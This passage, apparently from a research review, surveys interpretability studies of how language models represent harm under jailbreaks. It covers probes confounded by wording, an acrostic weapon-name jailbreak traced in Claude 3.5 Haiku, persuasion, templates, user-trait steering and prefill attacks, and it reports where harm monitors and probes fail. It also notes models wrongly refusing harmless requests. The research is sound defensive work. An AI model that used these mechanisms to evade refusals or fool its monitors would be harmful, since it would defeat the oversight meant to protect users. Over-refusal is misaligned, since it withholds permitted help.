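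*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) applied the two positions to conversations that approach a harmful goal over several turns. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, harmful conversations became easier to tell from benign ones as they went on, though Husieva and Alvarez note that later turns may state the harmful aim more openly. As a stand-in for refusal, the study used a direction separating successful attacks from failed ones, and the harm directions were only weakly aligned with it. The study did not include steering experiments.

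*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) shows how hard the distinction is to apply. The study tried to determine whether refusals of requests written in various encodings changed because the model lost the harm signal or because it failed to use an intact one. Its probe was reliable on only two of the encodings, and the paper withdraws the analysis.

### The token that ends the request

Most of these harm readings come from the last token of the request, so they can also reflect which token that is. If the harmful examples tend to end in a full stop and the harmless ones in a question mark, the difference between their averages will include the difference between the two punctuation marks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checks how much of the variation in harm readings the final token explains. The token accounted for the readings in 71 of 75 training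 runs.

Zhao and colleagues' data raise the same worry. Their refused harmless requests came from XSTest, and so did some of the accepted harmless requests used to compute the harmless average. The refused and accepted harmful requests also shared sources. If the states grouped by the style of a collection, or by how its requests end, they could therefore produce much the same pattern as if they grouped by harmfulness. The very last token was also the only one at which the pattern held in all three models, which is a little suspicious because the harm in most requests is plain a word or two earlier.

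Reply inversion is harder to explain this way, since a direction that encoded only punctuation would have no obvious reason to change a model's answer about harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* also corrects for the final token by comparing prompts only with others that end in the same one. After this correction, models trained on the same data still gave high harm readings to largely the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.74 across 21 training recipes. The readings therefore reproducibly reflect something besides the final token, though it could still be a feature of the wording.

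## Probes that respond to wording instead of harm

Researchers usually take harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, each with its own typical phrasing. A probe trained to separate the two can succeed just by learning the differences in phrasing. If the probe relies only on those differences, its accuracy is not evidence that the model registered the harm in any sense.

High accuracy doesn't show that a probe responds to harm rather than wording. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B with F1 scores (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. It concludes that the hidden states already contain safety information in linearly separable form. But a classifier that had learned only the style of each benchmark could get similar scores. The probes also have 12.6 million parameters, while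 a linear probe would need a few thousand, so their scores don't by themselves show that the information is linearly separable.

### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly learn superficial patterns. They trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined a collection of harmful prompts with a collection of ordinary ones, such as Alpaca or Dolly. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

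Probe accuracy collapsed on harmful prompts from collections not used in training. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, trained with the ForbiddenQuestions collection, caught 1.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and none of those in HarmBench. It correctly classified 89.8% of the prompts in Dolly as harmless. Random guessing would have caught half of the harmful requests, so this probe had learned to treat nearly everything unfamiliar as harmless. Using larger models did not fix the problem.

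Wang and colleagues then ran three studies to find out what the probes had learned. One compared them with naive Bayes, a simple method that classifies text by how often its words and short phrases occur in each group. Naive Bayes reached 84% to 100% accuracy within the same collections, and usually more than 95%. This shows that the usual test is too easy to determine whether the probes also rely on word counts.

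The information measure from the first section makes the problem precise. Let W stand for the surface wording of a prompt, meaning its vocabulary and sentence pattern. The interesting quantity is what the hidden state h reveals about the harm label Z beyond what W reveals, and it has a ceiling:

I(Z; h | W) ≤ H(Z | W)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the wording is known. If a word-count classifier predicts the labels with an average error of 0.1 bits, at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty remain. Even a perfect probe could then add no more than 0.1 bits of information about the label. To learn more, researchers need prompts in which wording is a poor predictor of harm.

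Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original prompts and tested them on the cleaned versions. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with Dolly as the harmless training set, accuracy fell from 100.0% to 27.5% on AdvBench and from 99.3% to 18.0% on JailbreakBench. Across three models and four collections of harmful requests, accuracy on cleaned prompts was between 8% and 37%.

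The paper is inconsistent about what these percentages mean, and one caption describes the probes as highly accurate on the cleaned prompts. The figures make sense only if "harmless" is the correct label for a cleaned prompt. An accuracy of 27.5% then means that the probe still classified 72.5% of the cleaned prompts as malicious, because they kept the phrasing of malicious ones.

In the last study, Wang and colleagues tried to identify the patterns responsible. They used GPT-4o to rephrase the cleaned prompts, keeping the harmless content but changing the sentence patterns. With Alpaca as the harmless set, accuracy on AdvBench rose from 26.4% to 99.8% for the Qwen2.5 model. For Gemma, it rose from 24.4% to 82.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend on *instructional patterns*, the typical format and phrasing of a malicious request. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's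 harmless prompts, which the researchers attribute to *trigger words*, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process.

The cleaned prompts are strong evidence against these probes, but the rephrasing result is weaker than it looks because the researchers rephrased only harmless prompts. A probe that classifies anything unfamiliar as harmless would also score close to 100% on them, and the results on other collections suggest that these probes do roughly that. Including rephrased harmful prompts would have made the test fairer.

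Another of their results fits the wording account well. Classifiers that used only the first layer reached 94% to 98% accuracy within the same collections, and one layer of processing can do little to identify a request's purpose. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how closely the last token's hidden state aligned with a harm direction fitted at each layer. For harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, however, the alignment was near zero up to about layer 8, then rose steadily and exceeded 0.4 in the late layers. For harmless prompts, it stayed around zero. The paper reports that this pattern holds in four model families and under paraphrase, which a signal for fixed phrasing would not explain. The two results are compatible because two groups of prompts can differ reliably along a direction even when their alignment with it is weak.

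### Varying harm and alarming words separately

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested whether trigger words account for a probe's readings. The experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and a probe trained to separate AdvBench's harmful requests from Alpaca's ordinary ones. Before seeing any results, Kwon fixed a list of trigger words covering subjects such as violence, drugs and fraud, and used it to divide the AdvBench requests. The experiment had four groups of 120 prompts each.

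| Requests | Source | Refused | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without trigger words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless but alarming | XSTest | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless and ordinary | Alpaca | 8% | 0.035 |

The gap between 0.98 and 0.225 comes from comparing prompts in different collections. AdvBench and XSTest differ in phrasing as well as in harm, so either could explain the gap. Kwon bases the conclusion on the two AdvBench groups, which share a source and a style and differ mainly in their trigger words. Their scores are almost identical, so trigger words can't explain the gap for this probe. The difference in refusals between the two harmless groups, 59% against 8%, is only an upper limit on the effect of alarming words, because those groups also come from different collections.

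The model refused every harmful request, so the test could have missed a small effect of the trigger words on refusal. Kwon therefore repeated it on SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that refuses less often. SmolLM2 refused 66% of harmful requests with trigger words, 59% of harmful requests without them, and 12% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. The "clean" harmful requests excluded only the words on Kwon's list, so they could still sound alarming. For example, one asks how best to destroy a boss's car.

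This comparison does not rule out that the probe merely learned to recognise AdvBench phrasing, because such a probe would give both harmful groups the same high score. To rule that out, Kwon would have needed harmless requests phrased like AdvBench. Wang and colleagues built such requests, and their probes failed on them.

Kwon's better evidence that the probe responds to harm comes from XSTest, which contains both safe and unsafe prompts. The probe gave the unsafe prompts an average score of 0.49 and the safe ones 0.21, with an AUC of 0.79. It wasn't trained on XSTest, so AdvBench's style cannot easily explain a difference between two groups of XSTest prompts.

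### Scores on unfamiliar phrasing

The probe's average score of 0.49 on XSTest's unsafe prompts is still far below the 0.97 it gives to harmful AdvBench requests. It is also just under the usual threshold of 0.5, so the probe would probably miss a large share of the unsafe prompts. It flagged only 12% of the safe ones, well below the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found, but this is partly because it gives lower scores to unfamiliar phrasing in general.

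Kwon tried to correct this by adding a second collection of harmful requests to the training data. The average score rose by 0.40 for both unsafe XSTest prompts (from 0.49 to 0.89) and safe ones (from 0.21 to 0.61), and the false alarm rate rose from 12% to 64%. The probe got no better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.79 before the change and 0.78 after.

Kwon argues that this weakness doesn't affect the paper's main finding, covered in a later section, that harm scores are about as high for requests the model answers under attack as for those it refuses. Both groups come from AdvBench, so Kwon expects that any effect of phrasing should cancel out. The shared source would help rule out phrasing as the cause of a difference between the groups. But the paper found similar scores, which a probe that recognised only AdvBench phrasing would also produce.

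### A withdrawn claim about refusal

Wording can also mislead researchers about how harm relates to refusal. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kwon used XSTest to compute one direction for harmful content and another for refusal. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in the deep layers, so Kwon concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm.

The four-group test led Kwon to withdraw the claim. When refusal and harm don't match on XSTest, it is mainly because models refuse harmless prompts that sound alarming. The average state for refused prompts includes many of these, so the "refusal direction" partly encodes alarming vocabulary. This makes it less similar to the harm direction even if the model's refusals depend mostly on harm. With the four groups, the refusal direction in the middle layers was closer to harm (cosine 0.34) than to alarming wording (0.13).

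Zhao and colleagues found a similarly low cosine in Llama 2, but they also based their conclusion on steering experiments, so Kwon's withdrawal doesn't overturn it. The withdrawal does mean that a low cosine is poor evidence of separate features unless the prompts hold wording constant.

### Matched pairs and reworded requests

A later paper, *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), tested probes on harmful requests paired with harmless ones on the same topic and in a similar frame, so that wording would not help tell them apart. The probes had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on the broad data they were derived from, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

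Within a pair, however, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. Both requests have a similar topic and framing, so the probes must be responding to something else, plausibly harm. The thresholds carried over from the original data failed because they blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests along with at least 94% of the harmful ones. Other types of probe blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. A probe can therefore rank two similar requests correctly and still be useless for deciding whether either one is harmful.

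Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran the broadest test in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They collected 2,248 requests reworded so that the wording suggested the wrong answer. Harmful requests were given slang, misspellings or a respectable justification, and harmless ones were given violent words or typical features of a jailbreak. They tested 38 ways of reading harm in 15 models. Latent Guard, the detector built by Zhao and colleagues, had a median AUC of 0.62 when it read the last token of the request. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 0.75, but it was trained on more examples, 2,000 per class. Latent Guard reached only 0.65 when given the same examples.

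A trained linear probe did better, with an AUC of 0.809, so word counts cannot explain everything that probes detect. But Mishra and colleagues also trained a classifier on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate, small model produces to summarise a text's meaning. It reached 0.794 on the same examples. So the chat models' hidden states mostly added little information about harm beyond what a general-purpose summary of the text contained. The exception was harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and the probe was clearly better in all 15 models.

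Mishra and colleagues also checked whether the readings reflect each model's own decision to refuse. Take all the requests that model A refuses and model B answers, or the reverse. Let π_AB be the AUC with which A's harm score separates the requests A refused from those it answered, and π_BA the same for B. Their statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both models' scores track the same property of the text, each success for A is a failure for B, so an AUC of 0.7 for A means 0.3 for B, and Π is zero. If each score follows its own model's refusals, Π is positive. Latent Guard's Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the chat template. This is evidence from many more models for Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm from refusal. It also fits the deflationary reading, because a score that is nearly the same in every model may reflect the text more than anything particular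 to the model.

Training probes on more varied data changed which harmless requests they flagged. Latent Guard flagged a request for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Probes trained on many harmless but alarming requests largely avoided such mistakes. But with its threshold set on prompts of that kind, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping, while the models themselves refused about 4%.

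These results show that harm signals only partly meet the requirements for belief set out earlier. Probes are highly accurate on easy prompts but only moderately accurate on matched pairs, which are the better test. They do worse on uniformity, since an unsafe request in one collection can score 0.49 while harmful requests in another average 0.97. However, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm and found that one dominant direction captured much of what they had in common. Shared phrasing could also produce such a direction, but steering along it reduced harmful output, which makes that explanation less likely. Most plausibly, there is a common harm signal, and ordinary probes mix it with wording in proportions that depend on their training data.

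### A failed probe and a missing representation

When a probe misses a harmful request, the model may lack a representation of the harm, or the probe may have learned to detect something other than harm. Wang and colleagues attribute such misses to the probe. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on AdvBench and HarmBench, where the transferred probes had done badly.

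This is good evidence that the models can recognise harm, but they may have worked out the answer only when asked, as with the question that Zhao and colleagues added to their requests. The reported results also cover only Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where alarming words are a good guide to harm. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have shown whether they, like the probes, respond to wording instead of harm.

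A probe can also miss a harmful request because it reads the wrong token. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) embedded harmful requests in jailbreak templates and tested probes that read only the prompt's last token. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe caught 95.0% of the plain requests and 72.2% of the embedded ones. Doda then applied the same probe at every token. In each missed prompt where token matching could locate the original request, the probe gave a high score at the request's own tokens, but the score dropped by the last token.

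The highest score over all tokens also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt, so a high score somewhere in a prompt is almost no evidence that the model represented the harm all along. Doda had more success with a statistical model of how hidden states change across the user's text. This method caught 90% to 94% of the missed jailbreaks in three language models and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. The test did not include harmless requests in the jailbreak templates, so the method may partly be detecting the templates.

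A probe is most clearly at fault when a better one succeeds on the same model. This happened when Zhao and colleagues gave their detector examples of sexual content. Similarly, the linear probe in Mishra and colleagues' study handled persuasive framing once it had 2,000 examples per class.

Showing that a representation is missing is much harder, and better probes alone can't do it. Hidden states preserve much of the text, so a powerful enough classifier could detect harmful requests from them even if the model never did. Because the information is nearly always present in this sense, "missing" has to mean that the model hasn't put it into a form its later layers can use. Only interventions such as steering can test that.

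## Requests whose harm the model does not see at first

A model's hidden states can contain every part of a harmful request without the model having combined them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The user hid the name of a weapon in the initials of other words and asked the model to work out the word and explain how to make the weapon. The model wrote the word and began to comply, but stopped after one sentence and said it could not give detailed instructions. When the user asked openly, the model refused from the start.

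### One answer, stage by stage

Lindsey and colleagues use a more readable substitute for part of the model instead of a probe. The substitute has 30 million units called *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as a place or a type of request. For each prompt, they draw an *attribution graph*, which shows the features that led to the next token and how they influenced one another. The graph describes only the substitute, so they check it by turning features up or down in the original model.

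In the open request, the weapon's name activates features for weapons. These combine with "make" to activate features for making that weapon, which activate features for harmful requests and refusals. The refusal features raise the probability of "I", the usual first word of this model's refusals.

When the initials hide the word, this chain doesn't start. Separate groups of features pick out the first letter of each word, and each group makes the model more likely to write its letter. The researchers found nothing that combined the letters into the hidden word before the model wrote it. This fits the model's spelling, which was almost always right for the first three letters but had about a 10% chance of being wrong at the end. That would be odd if the model had already represented the whole word.

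At this stage the model was about as clearly deceived as any model in this literature, but a few traces of harm were still present. A feature that responds most strongly to making weapons, but also to making other things, was active on the words "make one". Two features related to harm or refusal were active just before the answer, at around 2% of their level on the open request.

Once the model had written the word, it had nothing left to decode, but it still didn't refuse. The graphs suggest that its next few words came mostly from copying and grammar. Two features that might relate to harmful requests were active on the word, at about 30% and 10% of their maximum activation on the open request. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model had recognised the subject by then but not connected it with the instruction to explain how to make one.

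Researchers tested this by artificially activating one of the features for making the weapon just after the model had written the word. The features for harmful requests became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general had much less effect. Across a range of strengths, it raised the probability of a refusal from almost nothing to at most 6%.

This is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, except that the researchers set the feature to ten times the value it reached later in the same answer, rather than to an ordinary value. Some of the effect may come from the size of that value. The general weapon features had only a weak effect, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

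The model recognised the request only when it restated the request at the start of its explanation. The features for making the weapon then rose to about 80% of their level when the request is made openly. The word "deceived" no longer fits after this point, but the probability of an immediate refusal was still only about 5%. One word into the instructions, about 30% of continuations still avoided complying. Once the model had named a first ingredient, it was very likely to continue to the end of the clause or sentence. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to pressure to stay self-consistent and grammatical. When a new sentence began, the features for harmful requests combined with features for new sentences to promote "However", and the model then refused.

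Within a few words, the model went from not seeing the harm, to registering the subject but not the request, to recognizing the harmful request but continuing because other pressures were stronger. A measurement of harm recognition at the end of the prompt would have covered only the first stage. The outcome was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers replaced one of the innocent words with another that started with the same letter, the model refused with high probability as soon as it had restated the request.

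The evidence about sentence breaks is mixed. The jailbreak became somewhat more effective when the user's instructions kept punctuation out of the answer, as the grammar explanation predicts. When the researchers switched off the features for new sentences, the model mostly dropped the "However" and refused outright if its attention patterns were held fixed, but kept complying if they were allowed to change. The sentence break therefore seems to matter mainly through attention, which the graphs don't explain.

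Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as existence proofs. The graphs show which active features produced an output but are poor at explaining why other features stayed inactive, which bears directly on the claim of deception. The substitute also reproduces the model imperfectly, so the model could in principle have represented the combined word in the part the substitute misses, though the spelling errors are the best evidence against that.

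### A refusal that misreads the request

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives preliminary notes on a companion case, in which the user spelled out the weapon's name letter by letter and the model refused. The graph contained no features that seemed specific to making the weapon, and the word "make" had little influence, although the researchers had expected the refusal to work as it did for the open request.

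They therefore asked instead how to *detect* such a weapon, which is a harmless question. The model refused again and wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create one. When they hid the word in the initials, the model answered the detection question in full.

Grammar seems to have contributed to this mistake too. Once the model had begun a sentence about what it does not provide, the sentence had to end with something objectionable, and creating the weapon was a plausible choice. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the model completed the sentence with "bomb detection", which correctly describes the request.

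Anthropic's researchers could not identify what triggered the refusal. They speculate that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training, but they have no direct evidence. Whatever the cause, a refusal is poor evidence that a model has understood why a request is harmful.

The notes also include a warning about the labels researchers give to features. In the published examples, some features looked specific to making bombs, but they responded about as strongly to other text, including usernames and a question about slang. The account of the initials case depends on distinguishing features for a weapon from features for making it, so it is only as reliable as those labels.

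### A more charitable view of the user

A request that is easy to read can also look innocent because of who seems to be asking. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues studied this in *Who's asking?* (2024), mostly on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had another model rewrite harmful requests to be less blatant, and Llama 2 answered 39% of the 100 they used for testing.

The researchers then steered the model along directions for traits of the user, such as altruism or selfishness. They had built each direction from contrasting answers to questions about the trait. Subtracting the selfishness direction raised the response rate to 52%. Describing the user's character in the prompt worked less well. Mentioning most antisocial traits made the model answer less often, and curiosity was the only prosocial trait whose mention made it answer significantly more often. The researchers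 suspect that the model discounts what users say about their own virtues.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how steering changed the model's interpretation of a request by copying hidden states from the steered request into a new prompt, which had the model explain the user's motives. Subtracting selfishness made the explanations more generous. For example, the model described a request for misinformation about a current event as a "fictional study" meant to make readers think critically. It was also more likely to call the user's motives "good" rather than "bad" than when selfishness was added.

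The copied states already contained the steering direction, so the model may have been describing the unselfish user the researchers had just added, without reinterpreting the request itself. The deception may therefore only appear to work through a change of interpretation.

The selfishness direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the study's refusal direction at the layer where steering worked best, so subtracting it could have weakened refusal directly. But the researchers had built both directions from "Yes" answers, which probably accounts for some of the similarity. Subtracting the refusal direction raised the response rate by only 7.7%, to about 42%. Loss of refusal therefore does not explain the whole effect, and a more charitable reading is plausibly part of it.

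The experiment provides less evidence about ordinary jailbreaks, because users can't edit hidden states and the claims users can make about themselves mostly backfired.

### Persuasion, strings and templates

Persuasive rewording is a more realistic way to change how a model interprets a request. Zhao and colleagues found that it could turn the harm score negative, whereas appended strings and prewritten templates mainly lowered the refusal score. Their detector's results show this contrast clearly for Llama 2 but not for the other models. Most of the persuasive prompts that worked on Llama 3 and Qwen2 still had a positive harm score, so by this measure persuasion usually did not hide the harm from these models. On Qwen2, templates turned the score negative almost twice as often as persuasion did, and on Llama 3, 9% of the successful appended strings also turned it negative. One therefore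 can't tell from the type of jailbreak alone whether a model has failed to register the harm.

Persuasion probably lowers the harm score because it replaces the blunt phrasing that harm probes partly respond to and gives the request a respectable purpose. It can also change what the user is asking for. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the user also expresses an interest in preventing attacks in the reworded request for a hacking strategy, so a somewhat lower harm score would not be a mistake.

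Some of the drop also comes from the detector. Mishra and colleagues' linear probe succeeds on persuasive justifications, which suggests that the hidden states retain information about the harm that a simple comparison of averages does not detect.

### Lower harm readings across many jailbreaks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) give the loss of recognition a much larger role. They applied 26 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests. Their main analysis covers four chat models that are easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They repeated parts of it on three Llama models that resist most of these jailbreaks.

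Their harm direction comes from pairs of requests. ChatGPT rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one while keeping most of the words and the sentence structure, which should limit the influence of wording. They then measured how closely the hidden states aligned with this direction. For plain harmful requests, the alignment rose steeply towards the end of the prompt. It was lower with successful jailbreaks, and the difference was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

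Jailbreaks that produced larger drops weren't clearly more successful. One of the largest drops came from a jailbreak that places the request among unrelated writing tasks. It succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, while a role-play with a smaller drop succeeded 97% of the time. The writing-task prompt also ends with a harmless task, so a reading taken at its end may appear harmless only because the last task is. Ball and colleagues say that where the drop is small, the model may recognise the harm but fail to refuse, or its tendency to follow instructions may prevail.

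They also tested whether losing the harm signal helps the jailbreaks succeed. For each type of jailbreak, they computed a *jailbreak direction*, the average difference between the hidden states for a request with the jailbreak and without it. Subtracting one type's direction also stopped most successful jailbreaks of other types. They then removed the part of the jailbreak direction that lay along the harm direction and repeated the subtraction. The table shows the percentage of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked after each intervention.

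| Model | Jailbreak direction subtracted | Same, with its harm component removed | Random direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |

In the models other than MPT 7B, the jailbreak direction lost between about half and three quarters of its advantage over a random one. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism in almost all the models, but not the only one. The result for Llama 2 is based on 37 successful jailbreaks, because so few worked on it.

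### Lost recognition or lost refusal

All of this assumes that the harm direction represents harm. Zhao and colleagues argue that readings at the last template token mainly measure refusal, and they list an earlier version of Ball and colleagues' paper among the studies that take readings there. Because a model by definition accepts a successful jailbreak, its hidden state at that token will resemble those for harmless requests it accepts, whether or not it has registered the harm. On this view, the lower reading shows only that the jailbreak worked.

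The objection also applies to the steering results. If the direction mostly encodes refusal, the table shows that jailbreaks work largely by suppressing refusal, which nobody disputes. Ball and colleagues checked their direction by adding it to harmless requests, which made the models refuse, but adding a refusal direction would do the same. The matched pairs don't separate harmfulness from refusal either, since the models refuse most of the harmful requests and presumably answer most of the rewritten ones.

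Their best reply is a second harm direction, averaged over every token of the request. Refusal should influence it less, because most of those tokens come well before the model settles on an answer. Jailbreaks still lowered the readings, but by less than with the first direction in every model except MPT 7B.

This is some evidence that the models register less harm, and the smaller drops suggest that refusal accounted for part of the original result. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because although the new direction comes from the whole request, the comparison still uses hidden states at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues say that refusal dominates. The average also includes many early tokens that precede anything harmful, so it may be an imprecise measure of harm.

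Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two positions encode different things is also uncertain. It relies heavily on the reply-inversion task, which Reblitz-Richardson could not convincingly reproduce on Llama 3.1. However, Mishra and colleagues' comparison of models supports the claim.

Jailbreaks create a further problem for reading at the end of the request. If the jailbreak appends a string, the last token belongs to that string, and if it uses a template, the last token may belong to the template. Doda's token-by-token readings showed that the score can be low at the end of a prompt even when it is high earlier.

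The objection seems right that lower readings at the end of the template do not, on their own, show that a model no longer registers the harm. But Zhao and colleagues also find lower harm scores under persuasion at the position they prefer, so both sides accept that some jailbreaks reduce the harm signal. They disagree about how many do. A better test would restore the harm signal at the request's tokens to its value for the plain request, leave the template markers alone, and check whether the model refuses.

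### One mechanism or several

Ball and colleagues found that their jailbreak directions work across types of jailbreak, and they take this as a sign of a shared mechanism. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes on five models to predict from the prompt's last token whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two when the training data included the same kinds of attack.

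Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left out one at a time. The probes' accuracy on the omitted method averaged below 70% in most cases and was often worse than guessing. They transferred better only in Ministral 8B, the model with the least safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

The probes may have transferred poorly simply because they learned which method a prompt uses and how often that method works, which would not help with methods missing from their training data. A probe could do well this way because success rates varied widely between methods, with a median of 4% on Llama 3.1 8B and a maximum of 40%. However, steering with the probes changed how often the models complied, so the probes had captured something that affects the output.

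The two findings are also compatible. Many jailbreaks could share an effect late in the process, such as weaker refusal, but produce it in different ways, some by hiding the harm from the model and others without hiding it. Kirch and colleagues' probes can't distinguish these cases, because they predict whether a jailbreak succeeds, not whether the model registers the harm.

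## A harmful request recognised and answered anyway

When a jailbreak rewrites or wraps a request, it may also alter the harm signal, so it is hard to tell what the model recognised. A *prefill* avoids this problem by leaving the request unchanged. The attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer in an agreeable tone, and the model continues from there. Kwon's *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* mainly studies this attack. It argues that the models still represent the harm and that their refusal is "overpowered".

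The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher. Most of its experiments use four chat models that are tiny by current standards, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon ran the full set of causal tests on only two of them, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Kwon is unusually open about the controls, listing every check on the main results, including the roughly one third that did not support the claim they tested.

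### A harm score that the attack cannot change

On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the prefill lowered refusals of 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.975 for requests the model answered, 0.966 for refused requests and 0.055 for harmless ones. In a sample of 50 responses, two were refusals, and Kwon judged that 45 of the other 48 contained coherent harmful content. The other models showed the same pattern.

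| Model | Refusals without prefill | Refusals with prefill | Harm score of answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |
| Phi-3-medium 14B | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

The last column is less of a discovery than it looks, because the probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the prefill. That state is identical with and without the attack, so no prefill could lower the score, however well it worked. Kwon acknowledges this.

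The comparison with refused requests adds little either. The model refused so few requests after the prefill that Kwon had to use requests it refuses without one. Since the model refuses nearly all harmful requests without the prefill and answers nearly all of them with it, the two averages cover nearly the same requests and could hardly differ. For the same reason, a monitor that reads the prompt "catches" every attacked request only in the sense that it was already good at telling AdvBench from Alpaca.

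The harm score was already high before the answer began, and the model answered anyway. To the extent that the probe tracks harm, the model had registered the request as harmful. The score does not show what happened to the harm signal once the answer began.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Shallow to Deep* that the signal fades. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a probe trained at the end of the request was over 98% accurate there but fell to about chance once a prefill had begun. They conclude that the model "loses sight" of the harm. One of Kwon's controls casts doubt on that interpretation. At the start of the answer, the hidden state's position along the harm direction fell from 2.80 to 0.22 under the prefill, but it fell further, to −0.82, when the answer opened with the promise of a fun fact. A measurement at that point depends heavily on the words there, so a low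 value doesn't show that the model has lost track of the request.

### Three ways to restore refusal

In causal tests, Kwon looked for changes inside the model that make it refuse despite the prefill. The first test replaced the hidden state at the start of the answer with the average state for harmful requests, and refusals returned to 100%. But the average state for *harmless* requests had the same effect. Either replacement interrupts the text in progress, and the model then falls back on refusing, so the result is not evidence that information about harm caused the refusals.

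Three gentler interventions did better than their controls. All the figures are for Qwen2.5 1.5B under the prefill, where it refuses about 3% of harmful requests.

| Intervention | Harmful requests refused | Control | Refused in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction throughout the answer | 48% | Random direction of the same size | 14% |
| Add the model's own refusing state early in the answer | 74% | Random direction of the same size | 0% |
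| Cut attention to the prefill early in the answer | 24% | Cut the same amount of attention elsewhere | 1% |

The 14% is an average over 24 random directions, one of which reached 60%. On requests not used to find the harm direction, the figures were 42% for the harm direction and 13% for random ones. Adding the harm direction therefore has an effect of its own, although adding a random direction can account for a good part of the total.

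When the direction is added matters more than how much of it is added. In a test that matched the strength at each position, adding it only over the first half of the answer produced refusals 42% of the time, against 41% when it was added throughout. Adding it only over the second half produced refusals 6% of the time, even at double strength. The first half includes the prefill, and when Kwon left the prefill's tokens alone and added the direction only over the words the model had generated, refusals reached 3% at most. So the direction works mainly by changing how the model processes the words that the attacker supplied.

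Restoring refusals also takes a large addition. Kwon scales the direction to the typical size of the hidden states in that layer, so the addition is about as large as the state it changes. Half that strength restored no refusals. The addition is probably well above the ordinary value that Harding's test for misrepresentation requires. The result shows that the harm direction can lead to refusal, but not that the model would have refused if an ordinary harm signal had been present at those positions.

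For the second test, Kwon averaged the model's hidden states early in its answers to 260 requests, once without a prefill, when it refused, and once with a prefill, when it complied. Subtracting the complying average from the refusing average and adding the difference to the hidden states early in the answers to 100 other requests restored 74% of refusals. In Phi-3-mini, the figure was 69%, compared with 2% for a random direction.

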